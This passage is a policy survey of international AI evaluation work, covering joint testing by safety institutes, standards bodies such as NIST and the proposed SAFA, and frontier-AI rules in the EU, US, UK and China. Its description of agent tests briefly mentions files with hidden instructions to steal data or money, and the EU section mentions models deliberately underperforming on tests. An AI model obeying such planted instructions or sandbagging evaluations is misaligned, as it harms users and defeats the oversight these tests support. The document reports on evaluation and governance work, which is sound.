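Translation caused other differences. One English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy", which sounds more innocent. Canada's institute, which reviewed the Cantonese answers, also found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada. Reviewers could also disagree about very similar answers. A French reviewer thought one answer about disabling copyright protection was detailed enough to act on, but the reviewer of the English version did not. Still, Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between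 English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) calls Kenya's part in the exercise "extractive collaboration". Kenya's institute reviewed the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them, but it did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test, and it had no documented right to rerun the test if a result looked wrong. The criticism is fair for this exercise, though Kenya had a larger part in the next one, for which it wrote ten fraud tasks and their tools.

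The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes a separate set of cyber tests that Britain led. Mistral Large attempted the 40 Cybench tasks ten times each in English and Korean, and answered 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark ten times each. The summary contains no scores. The members reported that they spent much less time reconciling results than in the pilot because they had agreed on prompts beforehand and run everything in Inspect.

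### Agents that leak, defraud and hack

The institutes tested agents in the third exercise, in July 2025. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands of work.

Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which tested two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and file search. Some tasks were plainly malicious, and the agent passed only if it refused. In others, the request was harmless but a file or web page contained hidden instructions to steal data or money. A third group tested carelessness, for example by having an agent post some draft tweets, one of which contained a password. The larger model, whose weights are private, passed an average of about 46% of tasks across the languages, and the smaller open model passed about 23%.

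These figures are hard to interpret because they mix safety with competence. An agent could fail a harmless task because it could not operate the tools, and in English such failures affected about 30% of the harmless tasks. The testers caused some of these failures by translating a name in a task but not in the matching tool, which stopped the tool from working. A more capable agent might make fewer mistakes with the tools and also carry out malicious requests more effectively, so a higher pass rate would not necessarily mean it was safer.

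Judging agents was also harder than judging chatbots. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the two judge models disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time on average. Some agents began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. Human reviewers failed them for starting, while some judges passed them because they had not finished. People also disagreed with one another, for instance about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

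Britain led the cyber strand. UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models, labelled E and F in the report, on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 easier hacking tasks. They first checked that their setups were consistent, and then each changed different settings. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results.

Success rates depended far more on the benchmark than on the model. With the standard prompt, Model E solved about 68% of Intercode and 11% of Cybench, while Model F solved about 57% and 8%. A laboratory that reported only "success on hacking tasks" could therefore make either model look skilled or almost incapable, depending on the benchmark it used. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool had little effect on success, partly because the models found workarounds. For example, when the testers removed the Python tool, the models ran Python from the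 command line. This took many more tokens, about 120 times as many for Model F on Intercode.

Some failures came from faults in the tests. The instructions for one Intercode task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" when it was actually "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. More capable models might have worked around these faults, but the published success rates may still be too low, and by a different amount for each model.

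The exercise also shows how quickly advice about testing can go out of date. Doubling the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Model E used up its tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but mostly by repeating itself. UK AISI warned that more capable models might behave differently, and in its later capture-the-flag tests, models did keep improving well beyond 5 million tokens.

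Even the official accounts of the exercise differ on how temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, affected two of the models. In the full report, higher temperatures made Model E less successful and hardly affected Model F. UK AISI's summary swaps the two models. The full report is more likely to be right, because three of its analyses indicate that Model E was the one affected.

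### A new name and eight points of agreement

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from the Network's name, as reported in MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). Britain and the US had already removed the word from the names of their own institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the Network's name change as a "re-focus" on the science of measurement.

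The new name was more accurate in one respect, because the members had said from the start that their joint exercises were about methods, not about whether a model was fit for release. But the purpose of the work had also widened. The Network now wants better testing to help businesses and governments adopt AI, and its guide includes the example of software for screening job applicants. American aims changed too, and NIST's account of the meeting mentions promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence.

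In February 2026 UK AISI published eight points on which the members agreed:

- Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it.
- They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
- They should fit the amount of elicitation to the purpose of the test.
- They should check the quality of results, for instance by reading transcripts.
- They should report each test separately.
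- They should make the main findings clear to non-specialists.
- They should state how uncertain the results are and make tests realistic.
- They should consider different languages and cultures.

These principles address problems that arose in the exercises, but they would not make results match. The three institutes in the pilot could have followed all eight and still reported F1 scores of 73, 78 and 83 for the same model. The principles would help readers see why the scores differed.

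The members thought that templates for test reports could help but did not agree on how flexible these should be. They also disagreed about whether a test needs a risk model, an explanation of how the ability it measures could lead to harm. Leaving this second question open is a serious omission for dangerous capabilities, because nobody can say how worrying a high score is without a risk model.

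### What the guide covers and what it leaves out

The members' next meeting of this kind was in Seoul in July 2026, during a large machine-learning conference, and they presented their first guide to good practice there. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide is for third-party evaluators and builds on an earlier American draft. Institutes also published papers on some of the questions left open in San Diego. Singapore's is about how to test a whole AI system rather than only the model inside it, and Canada's is about what evaluators should disclose. France's institute advises testers with little money to ask first which decision their results could change, and to start with light tests that show whether deeper ones are worthwhile.

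Several of the guide's recommendations address problems that the exercises exposed. The guide advises testers to check automatic judges against people, keep complete logs, number each version of a test, and start with small runs to catch faults. If the institutes in the pilot had done this, they would probably have found the cause of the GSM8K gap sooner.

But the Network's guide covers only existing tests that software can score. It leaves out expert assessment, uplift studies, most work with agents, red-teaming, other safeguard tests, tests of how a model tends to behave, and advice on building new tests.

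The guide leaves out at least half of the biological-risk testing in the Frontier Model Forum's list of published sources. Red-teaming exercises and controlled studies together appear on the list as often as benchmarks, and they often provide more direct evidence of whether a model would help an attacker. The guide probably covers an even smaller share of cyber tests, since capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges both require agents.

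The guide is most useful for the benchmark comparisons at the start of an assessment. Two laboratories that follow it should find it easier to agree on whether a model needs further testing. Much of its advice also applies to agents, and it refers readers to other documents for the rest. The members said in Seoul that their next guidance would give particular attention to agents.

The joint exercises included tests of hacking, but none of them tested whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon.

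### Tests by pairs of institutes

Two institutes working together have sometimes come closer to a full dangerous capability assessment. In late 2024, while the Network was running its pilot on school mathematics, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, both before release. They examined biological, cyber and software development capabilities. Two governments with close security ties can probably share sensitive test material more easily than ten can, but the other eight members have to rely on whatever the pair publishes.

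Smaller groups can also try more demanding experiments on method. Singapore and South Korea followed up the July 2025 exercise with a joint study, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which used 12 routine office and web tasks, such as preparing for a new employee. The study tested whether agents reveal passwords or send internal information to outsiders during ordinary work, when nobody is trying to trick them.

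The institutes agreed on the main features of the agent and on the marking criteria, but each built its own test environment. A finding that appears in both environments is therefore less likely to be caused by one team's code. In the Network's exercises on languages and on fraud, by contrast, Singapore had run most of the tests itself.

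## Standards bodies, official and industry-run

The Network's guides are advice from testers to other testers. A standard is more useful to outsiders because it sets out agreed practice in a numbered text that contracts, auditors and laws can cite. Official bodies have published standards on how organizations should manage AI, but their work on testing still includes little on dangerous capabilities. Three leading developers are planning their own standards body.

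### From proposal to standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are made up of national bodies, one per member country. A standard begins when a member proposes it and enough others agree to do the work. Experts write a draft, the national bodies comment, and the experts revise it. The draft passes the main vote if at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process usually takes about three years.

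Members aim for consensus, meaning that no important party maintains a serious objection. Drafters can reach it by replacing a disputed number with vaguer wording. "Use at least 50 million tokens per task" might become "use a budget suited to the purpose of the test", a rule that almost any laboratory could claim to follow.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares five developers' safety frameworks with international risk management standards. It describes such standards as best practices developed over decades and set down in documents that committees update every few years. Dangerous capability assessments have a much shorter history, so a committee has less settled practice to write down.

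NIST is trying to speed up standards development with "zero drafts", thorough proposals it writes with public input before a standards body starts work. NIST says people kept asking for both faster standards and a wider range of experts to write them, which are hard to combine. It chose two topics, documentation and testing. The testing draft would go first to INCITS/AI, a private-sector committee that represents the United States in SC 42, the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC. If SC 42 took it up, NIST would have no more influence over the text than a typical contributor.

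Even the fast route takes years. NIST announced the project in March 2025 and released the first public draft on documentation 16 months later. As of 30 July 2026, the testing draft was still an outline. If that draft reached SC 42 in early 2027 and took the usual three years, the standard would appear in about 2030.

### What a standard can fix

Some standards describe how an organization should run itself. SC 42's ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk reviews and records an organization uses to control its AI work. An auditor can certify that a company has and follows these processes, but two certified developers could still test the same model with very different token budgets and reach different conclusions. A related standard, ISO/IEC 23894, gives guidance on managing AI risks.

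A test-method standard sets out the procedure itself, so that two laboratories should get the same result from the same model. Such a standard could have prevented the gap between the Singaporean and American scores in the Network's first joint exercise. Standardizing the procedure does not make the tasks a better guide to real attacks, however.

A reporting standard specifies what a developer should disclose and in what form. An early example is NIST's documentation draft, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026) describes as a set of practical templates for documenting data sets and models. Two developers could fill in the same template after running very different tests, but readers could see the difference if the template asked for the right details. The standardized format that governments and companies promised in Paris would also be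 a reporting standard.

Eswatini shows why a country needs more than management standards to test AI systems. In October 2026 its standards authority opened a centre with AICE Africa to build Africa's capacity to assess and certify AI. According to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre*, the centre plans to draw on ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894. But it will also need validated assessment methods, qualified staff and accreditation before it can offer certification.

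### The American drafts

NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, deals most directly with dangerous capabilities. When NIST released the first draft in July 2024, it said the risks covered included help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and the use of deception to hide malicious activity. The document advises developers to anticipate misuse, plan for it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, and make sure the risk is under control before release. It also advises them to watch for misuse after release and publish information about how they manage it. It is closer to a management standard than a test method, so two developers could both follow it and still disagree about whether the same biology result was acceptable.

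NIST AI 800-2 covers how to run automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three groups of practices: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft also has a glossary. It is mainly for technical staff, though NIST also wants to help people who read test reports when deciding which AI systems to buy. The guidance applies to benchmarks on any subject, including pathogens. It does not cover uplift trials or expert-led attacks, but CAISI expects to write guidelines for further types of evaluation.

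This draft has already had some influence abroad. CAISI published it on 30 January 2026, and two weeks later the Network announced what it had agreed on automated testing. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) notes that the consensus reflects many of CAISI's efforts, including the draft. NIST has an interest in claiming credit, but the Network's guide of July 2026 also refers testers to AI 800-2 for advice on agents. Ten governments agreed on that guide within six months of the draft, while a formal standard would have taken years. They could move quickly partly because the guide is not binding.

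Two other NIST documents have a wider purpose. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* introduces AI 800-3, a report on making benchmark results statistically sounder. AI 200-2 helps organizations design their own tests, and *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes its four-stage method. Testers put a system through a series of "events" that produce data on whatever the organization wants to measure. This flexibility suits organizations with different needs, such as a hospital and a bank, but two laboratories could follow the method correctly and still produce tests that can't be compared.

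The planned testing standard is more relevant to comparability because it would settle the meaning of basic terms. NIST's *Outline* (2025) defines "evaluation" broadly as judging, by a documented method, how far something meets documented criteria. "Testing" is evaluation by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. "Verification" means checking that a product meets its specifications, and "validation" means checking that it suits its intended use.

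Under these definitions, GPT-6 Astra's score on ExploitBench came from a test. The experts' attack on a hardened browser was an evaluation but probably not a test, because experts improvise. Validation fits dangerous capabilities poorly because it requires testers to know who will use the model and for what, and a developer can only guess who will misuse its model. The outline's broad sense of "evaluation" would also conflict with the narrow sense in the Network's guide.

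NIST says the field is changing too fast for the standard to prescribe particular methods, and plans to summarize current ones in an appendix. The outline is more useful on how to interpret results. In it, NIST warns that findings about AI systems are often probabilistic and hold only for a limited time, and that testers need to make this clear when they share results. NIST also acknowledges that testers cannot evaluate some characteristics rigorously enough for people who need a high level of assurance. A regulator deciding whether to rely on someone else's biology assessment would need to know about both limits.

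| NIST document | Latest public stage | Coverage of dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1, misuse risk | Second draft, January 2025 | Direct, but as advice on managing risk |
| AI 800-2, automated benchmarks | First draft, January 2026 | Only how to run and report benchmarks |
| AI 800-3, statistics | Published report | None specific |
| AI 200-2, custom assessments | First draft, August 2026 | None specific |
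| Testing standard | Outline, July 2025 | None specific, and no prescribed methods |

All five documents are voluntary. AI 800-1, the most important for weapons and cyberattacks, is the oldest of the drafts. Comments on its second draft closed in March 2025 (NIST, *Guidelines*, 2024).

### European standards

Under EU law, a company that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, are writing such standards for the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's 2023 request to them concerned systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. It listed ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. "Cybersecurity" in the request means a system's resistance to attack, so a standard on that subject would not cover how to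 measure a model's ability to attack others.

The request did not cover standards on the dangerous capabilities of general-purpose models. For these, the Act lets developers rely on the Code of Practice until a harmonised standard exists. A committee turning the Code into a standard would still have a lot to decide, because the Code does not prescribe a single method of assessment.

### MLCommons and the limits of a common grade

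Industry groups can standardize a test without waiting for national bodies to vote. MLCommons, a non-profit known for its tests of computing speed, released the AILuminate safety benchmark in December 2024. It contains about 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories, including CBRN weapons. Software marks the answers, and each system receives one of five grades from "Poor" to "Excellent". Most of the grades depend on how often the system gives unsafe answers compared with reference models.

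AILuminate comes closer to a test-method standard than anything in NIST's drafts, because it tests every system with the same kinds of prompt and the same judge. But like xAI's limit on answers to restricted requests, it measures the finished product with its safeguards on, so a weak model that complied but gave useless instructions could get a worse grade than a dangerous one that reliably refused. Officials could get the order wrong if they used the grades to rank how dangerous models would be in the hands of a skilled jailbreaker.

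### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a more powerful body that would test the most capable models before release. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the group, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of the year or early in 2027. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the plan. A later claim that SAFA has already launched is unconfirmed.

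The Chinese financial journalist 李 (2026) summarizes SAFA's planned functions in detail in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and accredit independent auditors. Accreditation may come too late for the first audits, because *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed under the White House Accord to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026.

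The model for SAFA is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA writes rules, examines firms and can fine them or expel them from the business. It can do this because the law requires most brokers to join, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules. SAFA would at first have neither mandatory membership nor a government supervisor. A developer that disliked a test result could leave, unless its customers or insurers insisted on membership. Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had yet set out SAFA's enforcement powers.

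The companies originally wanted federal oversight. Stan reports that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. According to 李, the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed new AI regulation, and the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

SAFA would overlap with two existing bodies. One is the Frontier Model Forum, which lists supporting standards development as one of its three main tasks and counts all three companies as members. The Forum publishes common practices, but SAFA's planners want a body that can hold developers to them. The reports do not explain why the companies prefer a new organization to a stronger Forum. One possible reason is that the Forum's other members, including Meta, would have to agree to the change.

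The other overlap is with CAISI's testing. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports industry concerns that CAISI lacks the expertise and money to examine increasingly complex models. Some members of SAFA's working group wanted to add tests to those CAISI runs, but the group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI. If SAFA and CAISI used different harnesses and budgets, a model could receive conflicting verdicts in the same country.

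SAFA would also decide which models count as frontier models. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, though SAFA's standards could later cover their models if those models became capable enough. An attacker can download an open model and remove its safeguards, so a system that left these models out could miss some of the dangerous capabilities that are easiest to access.

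### Where cooperation becomes collusion

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to use the same harness and publish the logs carries little legal risk, because each company still decides when to sell its model. The risk grows if competitors agree not to release models above a certain score, and it is highest if they agree to slow down together. SAFA could face more of this risk if it went from describing tests to deciding what should follow from the results.

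On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They claim that the companies agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs rely largely on events of 12 September, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown and the leaders of the other three companies publicly supported it.

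The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own. They also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They object to private coordination, and the reported allegations concern the slowdown rather than common tests. Even a victory would not make shared testing standards illegal. The case was still at an early stage on 27 October, when the plaintiffs were opposing SpaceXAI's attempt to split off its part of the case and move it to arbitration, according to Koenig's *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (2026).

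Companies have some legal protection when they cooperate on research and standards. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits the damages they may have to pay for joint research that they have disclosed to the authorities. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *AI Pacing Agreements*, considers this protection only partial for agreements to slow development and suggests that companies involve the government or seek new legislation. Since 2004 the act has also covered standards organizations whose procedures are open, balance different interests and allow appeals, but this extension does not protect the companies that take part. SAFA would therefore have a legal reason to admit outsiders, but its founders could still be sued for what they agreed there.

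Courts have dealt with companies that misused a standards body. In the early 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring learned that an American fire-safety association might approve plastic pipe in its model code. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, which failed by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused to give one of the steel companies immunity from antitrust liability. The steel makers had raised safety concerns about plastic pipe, but the Court objected to people with a financial interest exploiting the association's procedures.

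### Who writes the rules

Smaller developers fear something similar from SAFA. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails, but says the dispute is over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the ...". Consistent with this position, Cohere later signed the Paris declaration, which promises common standards, as did OpenAI and Anthropic, according to BetaKit.

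A standard can favour its authors without any bad intent. If SAFA required every developer to run a six-month uplift trial with several hundred novices, Google could easily pay for it, but a small company might have to give up on a model. Large companies could also choose thresholds that their own models happen to fall below, or settings that suit their own software, as OpenAI did when it argued for testing models with their developers' settings. Stan also reports Bill Gates's more general objection that self-regulation is not enough for AI.

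Part of the companies' answer is Hassabis's argument that the body needs substantial funding, mostly from industry, to pay for first-rate technical staff and enough computing power for large-scale testing. The founders can also point out that they asked for federal oversight first, and OpenAI still wants the US government to establish formal safety standards and a regulatory body.

This is a good argument for making developers pay, but not for letting them control the rules. A body could collect fees from industry and still give outsiders a majority on its board, publish its drafts for comment and let small developers appeal. The reported candidates for SAFA's leadership include people from outside the three companies, such as Arati Prabhakar, a science adviser to President Biden, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Their independence would matter little if the founders could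 withdraw the money or overrule them on thresholds, and it is unclear from the reports who would make the final decision.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products. This would avoid a cartel and a costly bureaucracy, but every developer would have its own thresholds and tests, and outsiders would have no common basis for checking them.

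## What the EU, the US, the UK and China require

A developer that offers a model worldwide must follow the law in each place, whatever standards the industry agrees on. Suppose an American company trains a general-purpose model called Heron using 3 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. The company earned $2 billion last year and has signed both the EU's Code of Practice and the White House Accord. It plans to release Heron as a public chatbot in the EU, the US, the UK and China in March 2027. EU rules require the company to test Heron for dangerous capabilities. American state laws require it to publish how it assesses those capabilities, Chinese rules mostly require it to test for forbidden content, and British law doesn't require any tests.

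### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough that they could do serious harm on a large scale. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries this risk, and Heron used thirty times as many. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, estimated that 5 to 15 companies worldwide were above this threshold. These companies must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

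The Act says little about how to do this. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) fills in the details. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and adds that xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the Chinese developers are not on the list. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so CSET's description of the benefit of signing as a "presumption of conformity" is too strong.

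Heron's developer must finish its safety framework at least two weeks before release. The developer must then identify the risks, estimate how likely and how severe they are, and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. By the day of release, it must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report with all relevant test results, an explanation of how it scored the tests and elicited the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can accept the full report up to 15 business days late if the developer is acting in good faith and has already sent its reasons for going ahead. While Heron is among the developer's most capable models, the developer must usually update the report every six months.

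Signatories must carry out their evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour", which the Code divides into three requirements:

- Internal validity: the result is as accurate as possible within the test itself. Developers can show this by running enough attempts, keeping test answers out of the training data and reading transcripts.
- External validity: the result is a good guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. Developers can show this by recording how the test environment differs from the real world.
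- Reproducibility: other people get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. Developers can show this by having outsiders repeat the test, or by giving the AI Office the materials.

Singapore's first score for Llama 3.1 on school mathematics would probably have failed the first requirement, because the team's test setup hid correct answers. But results can meet all three requirements and still not be comparable. For example, METR got very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol under different rules on cheating, and each could be reproducible under its own rule. Two developers could also choose different tasks, budgets and harnesses, and each could justify its choices to the AI Office.

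The Code favours eliciting each model's capabilities with the prompts that work best for it over using the same prompts for every model. Developers must be at least as skilled at elicitation as the attackers in their risk scenarios, and must try to prevent the model from underperforming on purpose.

A qualified independent evaluator must also test Heron, unless Heron is no more dangerous than a model that has already been through the process. This comparison resembles the Frontier Model Forum's relative capability assessment. The company is also exempt if it cannot find an evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

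Under the Code, 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. Some developers allowed less in 2025, before the Commission could enforce the rules. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares companies' safety practices, that it had never given an outside evaluator more than three weeks (15 business days) of continuous access before release. Google DeepMind allowed three to five weeks. It switched off the filters around its model but did not provide a version without trained-in refusals, which the Code says evaluators should have where appropriate.

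The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), it can demand information, obtain access to a model or order a recall. The AI Act also allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Heron's developer, the maximum would be about $60 million.

### The United States

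No US federal statute requires a company to test a frontier model before release. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review, mainly because of cybersecurity risks. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the government asks for a month's access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Trump put off signing that draft after industry objected, according to PPC Land.

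Developers also make their own agreements with testing institutes. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that in May 2026, Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let both CAISI and UK AISI test their models before deployment. The tests cover risks to national security and large-scale risks to public safety.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is a single page. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. The companies promised four layers of control:

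- internal monitoring of their models, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats and for unintended access to computer systems
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest

The Accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method, so companies can choose their own, though the signatories will meet to work on standards (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). After a meeting on 3 December, the White House set dates for carrying out the Accord. The companies committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committees review compliance by the same day (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). No law penalizes a company that misses these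 dates. In late October, Congress was still considering a bill with similar provisions, the FRONTIER Act (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

California, New York and Illinois have binding state laws that use the same basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, in practice every major developer in the world, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains.

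*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI safety laws of California, Illinois and New York. All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They cover expert-level help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from human control. California and Illinois count a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. New York's casualty threshold is 100.

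Heron's developer must publish a framework that explains its capability thresholds and safeguards. With each new model, it must also publish a report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outsiders took part. The company chooses the thresholds and runs the tests itself. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's will apply from 1 January 2027. Illinois's law takes effect the same day, but its framework requirement starts a year later.

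From 2028, Illinois will also require an annual audit by an independent third party. The auditors will check whether the company complies with the law and whether its internal controls work, which is different from retesting the model. A company with lax thresholds could pass if it followed and disclosed them properly. However, the auditors must have technical expertise in frontier safety, so they may still notice a weak test.

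### Britain and China

Britain has no frontier AI statute. UK AISI tests models by agreement with developers, and it cannot fine a developer that refuses or block a model's release. Microsoft's agreement covers research on evaluating dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and on how chatbots behave with users in sensitive situations, but another company could agree to something narrower.

China has binding rules for generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, a company that offers such a service to the public must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The requirement doesn't depend on computing power, so it can cover a small model behind a popular chatbot. It doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, even if they are far more capable.

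In February 2024, a Chinese standards committee issued technical requirements that list 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values" (including subversion, terrorism and obscenity), discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and answers that are too unreliable for sensitive services. Testers draw questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer. The committee urges companies to watch for models helping with malware and with biological or chemical weapons, but the requirements include no test of how much help a model could give.

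These percentages, like xAI's limit on answers to restricted requests, measure how the finished product behaves, so a dangerously capable Heron could pass by refusing reliably. Chinese developers can test for more than the filing requires, and Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that its outside evaluations covered scheming and cyberattacks. If a company breaks the filing rules, the authorities can order it to correct the problem or suspend the service.

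### Heron's duties in each place

| Place | Trigger | Hazards | Who tests or checks, and when | Reports | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | More than 10^25 operations | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and other systemic risks the developer identifies | Developer and usually an independent evaluator, before release | Model Report to the AI Office by release; first incident report within 2 to 15 days | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; recall |
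| US, federal | The company's own agreement | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to systems | Developer; government by agreement, with about a month's access before release; external auditor under the Accord | Auditor's findings to a board committee | None |
| California | More than 10^26 operations and, for the main duties, $500 million in revenue | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and crimes without human oversight, escape from control | Developer, before release | Public framework and model report; incidents to the state within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
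| New York | As in California, plus $100 million in computing costs | As in California | As in California | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois | As in California | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly compliance audit from 2028 | As in New York; from 2028, audit report to the state and a redacted copy to the public | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
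| UK | The company's own agreement | By agreement | UK AISI, by agreement | By agreement | None |
| China | A public service that could influence opinion | Mostly forbidden content, discrimination and violations of rights | Provider, before launch | Security assessment and filing to the regulator | Order to correct or suspend the service |

Because the triggers differ, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would come under the EU's rules but none of the three US state laws. Only the EU treats harmful manipulation as a separate subject, so a developer that wanted one set of tests for the West would have to add it to meet the EU's rules.

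### Duplication, and two real conflicts

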